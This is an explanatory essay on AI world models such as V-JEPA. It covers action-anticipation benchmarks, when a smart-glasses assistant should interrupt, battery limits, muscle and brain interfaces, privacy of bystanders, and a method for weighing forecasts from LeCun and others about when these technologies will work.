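Suppose a test has 90 clips of "take plate" and 10 of "peel ginger". A model gets 72 of the "take plate" clips right and none of the "peel ginger" clips. Its score is the average of 80% and 0%, or 40%, although it got 72% of all the clips right. The measure therefore penalises a model that learns only common actions.

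V-JEPA 2's score of 39.7 is good by the standards of the field. Five random guesses would score about 0.14, and the best earlier model in Meta's comparison, which used a language model with 8 billion parameters, scored 27.6. But averaged across kinds of action, V-JEPA 2's five guesses missed the right answer 60% of the time, and an assistant that speaks aloud can't offer five guesses.

The figure also comes from the validation set, whose labels researchers can see. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JFAA*, won the 2026 Epic-Kitchens challenge by training a small classifier on the frozen representations and predictions of V-JEPA 2.1. Their system scored up to 39.6 on the validation set but only 27.95 on the official test, whose labels are secret. They had used the validation set to choose between versions, which could explain a small part of the gap. The two sets also contain different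 mixtures of actions. The system scored 30.90 on participants absent from the training data, so unfamiliar people don't seem to be the main problem. It scored only 21.65 on rare actions.

Part of the difficulty comes from the people being observed. *TAP-JEPA* (Wang and Xu, 2026), which came second with a score of 27.91, gives an example in which the model was shown an onion and predicted "take onion", but the cook cut it. Either action was reasonable. No model can reach 100 if the cooks themselves haven't decided what to do, so the score understates how much a model has learned about kitchens. But an assistant has to cope with the same uncertainty, so the score does reflect how hard its task is.

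One second's notice is too short for spoken advice. "That pedal loosens the other way" takes 2.4 seconds to say, at six words and 150 words a minute. If the glasses need another second to process the video, they have to predict the push more than three seconds ahead. *VL-JEPA* (2025) reports how quickly validation scores fall as the model predicts further ahead.

| Model | 1 second ahead | 2 seconds | 4 seconds | 10 seconds |
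|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2, largest version | 39.7 | 28.6 | 19.3 | 8.2 |
| V-JEPA 2, smaller encoder | 32.7 | 23.4 | 15.9 | 7.1 |
| VL-JEPA, same smaller encoder | 34.2 | 26.0 | 19.4 | 11.7 |

VL-JEPA, which predicts representations of text, loses less performance when predicting further ahead. Perhaps what happens in the next few seconds depends mostly on where the hands are moving, while what happens later depends mostly on the person's goal, which is easier to capture in words. On COIN, a set of instructional videos, the model named the next step correctly 56.2% of the time. Instructional videos are more orderly than real repairs, because the person on screen has planned the steps and rarely has to go back for a part.

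### When to interrupt

Predicting an action is also different from recognizing it as a mistake. Many people push the left pedal the wrong way, so a network trained on video of them could predict the push accurately without flagging it as unusual. To give advice, the assistant has to predict the result of the push and compare it with the goal.

Because mistakes are rare, false alarms are a serious problem. Epic-Kitchens contains about 90,000 actions in 100 hours, or about 900 an hour. If 9 of those 900 were mistakes worth mentioning, and an assistant caught 8 of them but also objected to 5% of the other 891 actions, it would interrupt 53 times an hour and be wrong 45 times. For half of its interruptions to be justified, it could object to no more than 0.9% of the correct actions. The anticipation scores give no evidence that current models are close to this.

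Some warnings are worth giving even when they are probably wrong. If a useful remark saves the wearer a time B, and a needless one wastes a time C, the assistant should speak when its probability of being right, p, satisfies

p > C/(B + C)

Suppose a needless remark wastes 10 seconds. A warning that saves 10 minutes of struggling with a pedal is worth giving if p is above 1.6%. A tip about a handier spanner, which saves 5 seconds, is worth giving only if p is above 67%. The rule works only if the assistant's probabilities are accurate, which recall-at-5 doesn't measure. It also ignores the chance that a wearer who hears too many useless remarks will switch the assistant off and miss an important one.

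*Embodied AI Agents* calls for devices that answer questions and judge when to speak, but its tests cover goals and plans, not timing. *Egocentric Co-Pilot* compared nine systems, including commercial devices and a human assistant, but asked only four people to rate how well each had understood and carried out a task. They rated records of the sessions instead of living with the devices. A better test would run for weeks and count how often wearers acted on unprompted advice, ignored it or turned it off.

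### Predicting what a moving wearer will see

Anticipation models estimate what the wearer will do, while action-conditioned models predict what the wearer will see if they move in a particular way. Bai, Tran and colleagues, including LeCun, built an action-conditioned model called PEVA and described it in *Whole-Body Conditioned Egocentric Video Prediction* (2025).

PEVA takes past frames from a head camera and a movement of the wearer's body, and generates the next frame by denoising. It represents each movement with 48 numbers: three for how the whole body moves and three for the rotation of each of 15 upper-body joints. It can chain its predictions into videos of up to 16 seconds. In the garage, such a model could predict that turning left would bring the washer into view, provided it still had a record of where the washer was.

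The researchers also tried using PEVA to plan. They used it to predict the results of several candidate arm movements, then chose the one whose predicted final frame looked most like a picture of the goal. This was a preliminary test on recorded video, and nobody wore a device that gave advice. PEVA learned from people in motion-capture suits. Ordinary glasses can track the head, but they see the arms only part of the time, so they would have to estimate most of the 48 numbers. A hand turning a spanner also looks much the same whether the thread is tightening or loosening.

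### Battery life and delay

A battery's life in hours is its energy in watt-hours divided by the average power in watts. The table shows how long a pair of glasses with a 1 watt-hour battery would last at different power levels. The middle row uses an assumed power for a device that films and transmits all the time.

| What uses the power | Average power | Battery life |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly idle glasses | 0.125 watts | 8 hours |
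| Camera, processor and radio running continuously | 1 watt | 1 hour |
| A desktop graphics card, the Nvidia RTX 4090, at its rated power | 450 watts | 8 seconds |

Meta advertises up to eight hours of battery life for its second-generation Ray-Ban glasses, but that figure is for "typical use", with the camera off for most of the day. When live AI arrived on the first generation, The Verge reported that it ran for about half an hour on a full charge. The advertised battery life therefore doesn't apply to continuous watching.

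The graphics card is in the table because V-JEPA 2-AC used one to plan its robot movements, taking 16 seconds per action. Running the card at full power would drain the glasses' battery halfway through planning the first movement. Anticipation takes much less computation than planning, because the model makes one prediction instead of comparing thousands. V-JEPA 2's largest encoder has about a billion parameters, which take up 2 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit in a modern phone. A phone with a 15 watt-hour battery could devote 3 watts to the task for five hours if it did nothing else.

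A sensible division of work would keep the sensors and a simple trigger on the glasses, run the encoder and short predictions on the phone, and send difficult questions, such as which way a thread runs, to a language model on a server. Using the server adds network delay and requires reception, so urgent warnings need to run on the wearer's own devices. Meta suggests its models could alert people to obstacles as they move through crowded places. *EV-JEPA* (2026) proposes an elastic version of V-JEPA meant to run on devices of any size and across several devices.

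The assistant can also save power by turning VL-JEPA's representations into words less often. In *VL-JEPA*'s tests on videos averaging six minutes, one description every 2.85 seconds matched the quality of one every second. However, the method chose when to describe the video by grouping the representations of the whole recording, so live glasses would need a different rule. The encoder also has to keep running, and a change in the scene doesn't necessarily mean the wearer needs help.

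### Input from the muscles

A wearer with greasy hands may want to answer the assistant without touching anything or speaking. Meta's wristband measures the small voltages that forearm muscles produce when the brain tells the hand to move. *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction* (Kaifosh, Reardon and colleagues at Meta, *Nature*, 2025) reports the wristband's speeds. The team trained its gesture and handwriting networks on recordings from thousands of people, so the band works for a new user without individual calibration.

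The median new user made 0.88 recognised gestures a second, such as pinches and thumb swipes, and moved a cursor to 0.66 targets a second by bending the wrist. Users wrote a median of 20.9 words a minute with an imaginary pen, compared with about 36 on a phone keyboard. Training the handwriting network further on one user's data improved its performance by 16%. At the median speed, "Which way does the left pedal turn?" takes 20 seconds to write but less than 3 to say. The wristband is better suited to short replies, such as dismissing a suggestion with one pinch. Meta began selling it in September 2025 with the Ray-Ban Display, glasses that have a small screen.

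The wristband doesn't need a world model to recognise a pinch, because its network maps a pattern of voltages directly to a gesture without predicting what the pinch will do. But the band could help other people train world models. Muscle signals grow stronger as a person grips harder, so a recording from glasses and wristband together would contain some of the information about force that Brooks says video lacks. It would not measure the force at each fingertip, as a touch sensor does.

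### Implants, and finishing what the user began

Implanted interfaces record directly from the brain, and researchers develop them mainly for people who can't move or speak. Willett, Kunz and colleagues (2023), in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, placed electrodes in the brain of a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles. As she tried to speak, a network estimated the sounds and a language model turned them into likely words. She reached 62 words a minute with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and 23.8% of the words were wrong. Card, Wairagkar and colleagues (2024), in *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis*, reached 97.5% accuracy with a vocabulary of the same size, at about 32 words a minute in conversation.

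These systems decode an intention, and as with the wristband, this takes no model of the physical world. They do use prediction, because the language model favours words that make sense together. A camera could play a similar part for movements. By Bayes' rule,

P(intention | signal, scene) ∝ P(signal | intention) × P(intention | scene)

if the signal depends only on the intention. Suppose a paralysed person uses a robot arm to repair the bicycle. The brain signal favours the screwdriver over the spanner by 3 to 2, but the half-loosened nut in front of the camera makes the spanner nine times as likely. Multiplying gives odds of 6 to 1 for the spanner, or 86%.

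The same calculation can take control away from the user. If the user wants the screwdriver for an unusual reason, the system will still assign a high probability to the spanner and pick it up. Designers can reduce this danger by making the system ask for confirmation before any action that is hard to reverse, though this slows the system down.

After decoding the intended action, the system has to help complete it. The arm has to reach the spanner, grip it and turn it, and a person can hardly specify every joint angle through a noisy brain signal. Johannes Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, tested this kind of help with an electrode cap instead of an implant. A paralysed participant hit 3.9 times as many cursor targets with the AI copilot. He also moved blocks with a robot arm, which he couldn't do without the copilot.

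The copilot helped by inferring the goal and guiding the movement, so completing an action doesn't always require a learned world model. An ordinary robot policy may be enough for a familiar grip, while a world model is more useful when the object or task is new. But V-JEPA 2-AC is still too slow and unreliable to use when someone is waiting for a spanner.

### Recording the wearer and everyone else

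The pedal assistant's functions need very different amounts of recording. The challenge systems built on V-JEPA 2.1 anticipate an action from four seconds of video (32 frames at 8 frames a second), so a device could delete each frame soon after using it for this purpose. Finding the washer requires a record of the past several minutes, and learning the wearer's habits requires weeks of recording. A developer who wants to protect privacy can start by considering which functions justify keeping long recordings.

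*Y a-t-il des humains dans les World Models ?* (Chatellier, 2026) examines the data used to train world models. It is a study by the innovation laboratory of the CNIL, France's data-protection regulator, and not a ruling. It reports that LeCun has pointed to smart glasses as a source of first-person recordings that link images to movement. AMI Labs also lists wearable devices among the uses for its models, so the same device could eventually both collect training data and run the trained model.

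European law allows developers to train on very large datasets, but its minimisation principle requires them to consider beforehand which personal data they need. Chatellier argues that world models make this harder because their developers want so many kinds of data. He also warns that sensory data could count as sensitive or "highly personal", and finds little information on how companies would collect touch data. For video taken from the internet, he repeats the CNIL's concerns about children, material people regard as private, and the difficulty of having personal data erased.

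The study has little about bystanders, whose consent is hardest to obtain. The wearer can accept a company's terms before starting the repair, but a neighbour who walks into the garage to borrow a pump has not agreed to anything. Meta's glasses show a small light while recording, which is informative when filming is occasional. If the camera ran all day, the light would always be on, and the neighbour could not tell from it whether the glasses were being used to find a washer or were storing the neighbour's face.

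Camera glasses can be used to identify strangers. In 2024, two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, connected Ray-Ban Meta glasses to a face-search service and a language model, and found strangers' names and other personal details. They demonstrated the system as a warning and didn't release the code. European data-protection law exempts purely personal activities, but in the Ryneš case of 2014 the EU's Court of Justice held that a home security camera filming a public street fell outside the exemption. Glasses that film continuously outdoors could also fall outside it.

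Companies can already train on some of these recordings. Meta confirmed to TechCrunch in 2024 that it may train on any image that a wearer in the United States or Canada asks its AI to analyse. Under a similar rule, an assistant that analyses everything without being asked would give companies far more images to train on, and most of the people in those images would not have requested any analysis.

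*Embodied AI Agents* describes several technical protections. The device can store recordings and personal settings in encrypted form. In federated learning, the device trains a copy of the company's model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model, though outsiders can sometimes reconstruct the data from those changes. Differential privacy, which adds carefully measured noise, gives better protection but may make the model less accurate.

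Sending representations to a server instead of video may protect privacy less than it seems to. A decoder like the one trained for LeWorldModel can recover the overall scene, so the representations may still reveal who was in the garage. Encryption and noise also don't resolve the problem of consent, since they protect a recording that the neighbour never agreed to. Stopping the recording when another person enters the frame would address consent more directly, but it would make the assistant least useful in shared kitchens, workshops and hospital wards, where Fung and her colleagues hope to find much of their training video.

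## Judging forecasts of when it will work

Whether glasses that warn about a bicycle pedal are two years away or twenty depends on when the methods behind them will work. Researchers and company founders often offer dates, but their forecasts are hard to compare because they concern different events. A reader can weigh one in five steps:

1. Identify the event, precisely enough that people who disagree about AI would agree on whether it had happened.
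2. Find out when the speaker said it, preferably from the original talk or interview. "In five years" is useless without a starting date.
3. Work out how anyone could check it, including the deadline and who would judge.
4. List the evidence the speaker offered, such as a measured trend or a comparison with an earlier technology.
5. Consider what the speaker gains if people believe the forecast.

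LeCun's remarks at the VivaTech conference in June 2026 show why the first step matters. When he said "It's not going to happen next year," he was probably predicting that nobody, including the companies that build LLMs, would have a huge number of expert-level AIs working in parallel in 2027. He went on to say that there would be no "country of geniuses in a data center" next year either, using the phrase for such a system from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) quotes the first remark after listing the industries in which AMI Labs hopes to build applications, so the remark seems to be about AMI's products.

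Anyone can check the forecast at the end of 2027, though people will argue about what counts as a genius. LeCun supported it with his general case against LLMs, not a measured trend. He is executive chairman of AMI Labs, which benefits if investors doubt LLMs. But he made much the same case in 2022, when he worked for Meta and had no such company, so his financial interest can't fully explain his view.

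Company interests can favour distant dates as well as early ones. A founder who needs money next month may promise quick results, but one who has already raised a billion dollars for research may prefer a distant date, or none, because nobody can then say the company is late.

### Methods, products and human-level intelligence

A forecast that world models will "work" could mean that a method succeeds in a laboratory, that customers can buy something built on it, or that a machine matches people at everything. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun uses "advanced machine intelligence" for the kind of intelligence found in animals and humans, which need not reach human level. If he predicted it for 2035, a robot with the practical sense of a dog might be enough to make the forecast correct.

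The time between a working method and a product varies widely. LeCun recalls that nearly every speech recogniser on a phone used a neural network within eighteen months of the first papers showing that deep learning helped. But he also says an idea can take five to thirty years to change an industry, as deep learning did. Counted from his 2022 position paper, that range runs from 2027 to 2052. A working JEPA robot could therefore reach customers quickly, but his examples put almost no limit on how long the method will take to develop.

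LeCun is certain that machines will eventually match humans in all domains, and he thinks this will take a few conceptual breakthroughs. He gives no deadline for this forecast, so it can never be proved wrong, and it is little help in predicting the next ten years.

He seems to have been more specific in December 2025, on The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025). According to the podcast's description, he considers reaching dog-level intelligence harder than getting from there to human level. An AI-generated summary that a listener posted online has him saying that cat-level or dog-level systems might arrive in five to ten years if all goes well, and that human level might take more than twenty if unforeseen obstacles arise. Such a summary can easily drop a condition, so these numbers deserve less weight than numbers from a transcript would. Quoting only "five to ten years" as a forecast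 for human-level intelligence would also be a mistake, because that estimate is an optimistic one for animal-level systems.

ABC Money's *AI World Models Funding Explodes To $1B For LeCun Startup* (2026) quotes AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, as saying in March that AMI was not the type of start-up to have a product in three months, revenue in six and $10 million in annual revenue in twelve. He also joked that within six months every company would call itself a world model to raise money. *World Models AI*, a blog post by the software company Emergent, reports his estimate that the first usable models could take about a year. LeCun gave no definite date for the first model, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*.

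The table sets these beside forecasts about what other approaches can't do, including Brooks's argument about humanoid hands.

| Who and when | Forecast | Kind of event | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, January 2022 | No model trained on text will learn that an object moves with the table it sits on | Limit of a rival method | None ("never") | Wrong |
| Brooks, 2025 | Today's humanoids won't learn dexterity from video of people's hands | Limit of a rival method | None | Open |
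| LeCun, December 2025 (from a summary) | Cat-level or dog-level systems in five to ten years, if all goes well | Method | 2030 to 2035 | Open |
| LeBrun, March 2026 | Every company will call itself a world model | Use of a word | September 2026 | Wrong as worded, right about the trend |
| LeBrun, March 2026 | AMI will not have a quick product or quick revenue | Product | June 2026 for a product | Right about the product |
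| LeBrun, probably early 2026 (second-hand) | First usable AMI models in about a year | Method or product | About early 2027 | Open |
| LeCun, April 2026 | LLMs will not reach human-level intelligence | Human level | None | Cannot be confirmed |
| LeCun, June 2026 | No "country of geniuses" next year | Human level or beyond | End of 2027 | Open |

LeBrun's joke came closest to a testable forecast because it had a deadline. LeCun said on another podcast that "world model" was quickly becoming a buzzword, and Fei-Fei Li called it one of the "most overloaded terms in AI today", according to AP's *All the world’s a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building ‘physical AI’* (2026). That was in June, three months before the deadline. Scoring the forecast fairly would require counting how many AI companies used the term when raising money in March and in September.

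His forecast about products was also right, since AMI was still in its research phase in September and had nothing to sell. But the company could make this forecast come true by not releasing anything. The forecast of "first usable models" is more informative because AMI has to succeed at something for it to come true. But it is vague, since "usable" could mean a predictor that other researchers can download or a controller that a factory relies on.

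LeCun's statement about the table is the clearest failure, as the comparison with language-based models showed. His newer statements are broader, and Brown University (2026) quotes him calling the bet that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". A forecast that something will never happen can't be proved right, only wrong, and this one also depends on what counts as an LLM. In *Learning Abstractions*, he says that systems which generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose among them are "no longer pure LLMs". If such a system reached human level, he could say that his forecast was only about pure LLMs. Most of the systems that AI companies hope will reach human level already do some searching or use tools, so the forecast may prove true but have little practical importance.

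LeCun told Manyika that he had worked for at least ten years on predicting video, hoping that a system would learn how the world works from it. He correctly expected self-supervised learning to succeed, but he didn't expect it to succeed mainly in text, and he now says that learning from video is much harder. This misjudgment is a reason to discount his confidence about what text-trained systems can't do, and some reason to expect that learning from video will take longer to work than he thinks.

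### What the surveys forecast

Group forecasts are less influenced by one person's interests, but the first step of the procedure applies to them too. The Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* in June 2026. The median forecast for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with unusually accurate forecasting records.

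Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median answer put at 80%. If half of that 80% falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by then is

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

or about 40%. The year in which AGI becomes more likely than not must therefore be later than 2050. The calculation is approximate, because the middle answers to two questions may come from different people.

The institute defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This is a demanding standard for work such as law and programming, but a system could meet it without being able to do physical tasks such as clearing a dinner table. The median forecast therefore doesn't cover robots or most of what LeCun means by advanced machine intelligence. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating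 progress.

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, gives much earlier dates. In late July 2026, it forecast "weakly general AI" for August 2028 and the "first general AI system" for October 2032, with nearly two thousand people contributing to each forecast. The two dates are four years apart despite the events' similar names. The later date is still about eighteen years earlier than the institute's expert median. At least part of that gap comes from different definitions and different forecasters, so averaging the dates would not give a meaningful forecast for any of the events.

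### If language models do the research

Many people at the large AI companies instead expect language-based systems to automate AI research first and then find whatever methods are still missing, including those for video and robots. In that case, LeCun could be right that human-level intelligence needs a new architecture but wrong about who will discover it.

People who hold this view have made some unusually checkable forecasts. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had an automated research "intern", which does well-defined tasks lasting a few days under human direction, and that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder reported in May that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI building its own successor without human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028. Because he gave probabilities as well as dates, others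 can score his accuracy across many such forecasts. Both companies sell the systems in question and gain if customers and investors expect rapid progress.

LeCun expects AI to remain a tool for scientists "for a long time". He compares future systems to a staff of diligent research assistants who may solve individual problems better than their boss, though people will still choose the problems. One small test supports him so far. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are weak evidence, and the models have since improved.

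A forecast of when world models will work depends heavily on whether they still need a new idea or more data. LeWorldModel takes so little compute to train that automated researchers could try thousands of variations on it in a month. If a better loss function is all that's missing, they might find it quickly. But they could not speed up a robot's trials with real cups nearly as much, or quickly record years of touch data, so automated research will help less if dexterity depends on such data.

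Someone forecasting world models should therefore allow for both routes. Suppose human researchers have a 20% chance of finding a reliable method by 2032. Suppose also that there is a 40% chance that AI research is automated by 2030, and a 50% chance that it would then produce the method by 2032. If the routes are independent, the total chance is

1 − (1 − 0.2)(1 − 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.36

These inputs are invented, but they show that a person who doubts every current world-model company can still consistently expect the method fairly soon.

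### Extrapolating from two points

A measured trend looks more objective than an interview, but it can be just as weak. Take the reported doubling of scene consistency, from one minute for Genie 3 in August 2025 to two for Genie 4 in October 2026, a little under 15 months later. Suppose a robot developer wants a scene that stays consistent for an eight-hour working day, or 480 minutes. The number of further doublings is

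log₂(480 / 2) ≈ 7.9

At 14.7 months each, they take 9.7 years, so the scene should arrive in mid-2036.

Small changes to the assumptions move that date a long way.

| Assumption | Doubling time | Eight-hour scene |
|---|---|---|
| One minute for Genie 3, two for Genie 4 | 15 months | 2036 |
| The same, but starting from Genie 2's 60-second limit in December 2024 | 23 months | 2041 |
| "One minute" was really 75 seconds and "two minutes" 110 | 27 months | 2044 |
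| Each new version adds a minute instead of doubling | None | 2612 |

A straight line fits two data points as well as a doubling curve does. News reports can also get the dates wrong. The Indian Express, for example, describes the gap between the releases as nearly a year, and a 12-month doubling time would bring the forecast forward to 2034.

The two figures may not measure the same thing. If Genie 4's two minutes should be compared with the "several minutes" for which Genie 3 stayed largely consistent, there has been no growth. Both figures come from the company, and no outsider has published a measurement of either system with the same test.

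The trend might not continue. At Cosmos 3's rate of compression, eight hours of video takes up about 152 million tokens, 240 times as many as two minutes. But a developer who stores objects by their position in space, as World Labs partly does, might pass eight hours without going through the doublings in between. Even if a scene stays the same all day, it might not obey the laws of physics when a robot pushes something. METR's chart of time horizons covers many models released over seven years, and researchers still disagree about what it predicts.

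### When companies publish little

Outsiders would have better data on trends if companies published more measurements, but Google DeepMind and World Labs disclose little about their newest systems. Emergent reports that AMI Labs plans to publish papers and release much of its research openly, and some of its researchers have published papers this year.

The more secretive a company is, the less a forecaster can infer from its silence. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a company already has a robot planner that works in unfamiliar homes. If it would announce such a success within a year nine times out of ten, a year of silence lowers that chance to about 4%. If it would announce it only two times out of ten, the chance falls only to about 26%. A secretive company also hides its failures, so its demonstrations make its progress look better than it is.

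LeCun has long argued for openness. He told Manyika that unpublished advances don't count as research, because people inside a company can fool themselves when nobody outside checks their results. He also says that secrecy slows a laboratory and that no team of ten working in secret will reach human-level AI within a few years. He accepts that companies have reasons not to publish work that is close to a product. AMI will have to decide whether to publish such work if its models start to control machines for paying customers, and a fall in its publications could then mean either success or trouble.

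### Results that should change a forecast

The most informative results are likely if a forecast is right and unlikely if it is wrong. Another realistic generated video of a kitchen doesn't meet that standard, because video generators will probably keep improving whether or not they help robots.

A good milestone for planning with an abstract predictor would be a robot that tidies a table in a home it has never entered, chooses its own intermediate steps and plans each movement in less than a second. V-JEPA 2-AC was far slower and relied on people to choose the intermediate steps. An outside laboratory should run the trials and report every attempt. It should also test a policy built on a vision-language model, using the same robot and robot data. If the planner clearly won, LeCun's case would be much stronger. If the two did equally well, the result would be progress in robotics but not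 evidence for his architecture.

Martin Hebert, a roboticist and dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, told AP that a person whose knee hurts in the morning walks a little differently without thinking about it. Researchers could also test robots for this kind of adaptation by loosening a joint or fitting a heavier gripper, changes absent from the training data, and counting the attempts a robot needs to recover its earlier success rate. If it recovered within a few minutes and kept the improvement a month later, that would be evidence of lasting learning, which neither approach has yet demonstrated.

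Testing Brooks's forecast requires training the same robot to do a delicate task from video, with and without touch data. If robots trained without touch data came to match the others at tasks such as threading a needle or fastening small buttons, his argument would fail. The view that language models will find the missing methods would gain support if an AI system proposed and tested a technique with little guidance, and independent groups then found that it improved real robots.

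If AMI has released no usable model by the end of 2027, LeBrun's estimate will have been wrong by most of a year. Delays of that length are normal in research and should change a forecast only slightly. It would be a worse sign if careful experiments repeatedly showed that ten times more video made robots no better at handling unfamiliar objects, because that would be evidence against learning from observation itself, whichever company had trained the model.
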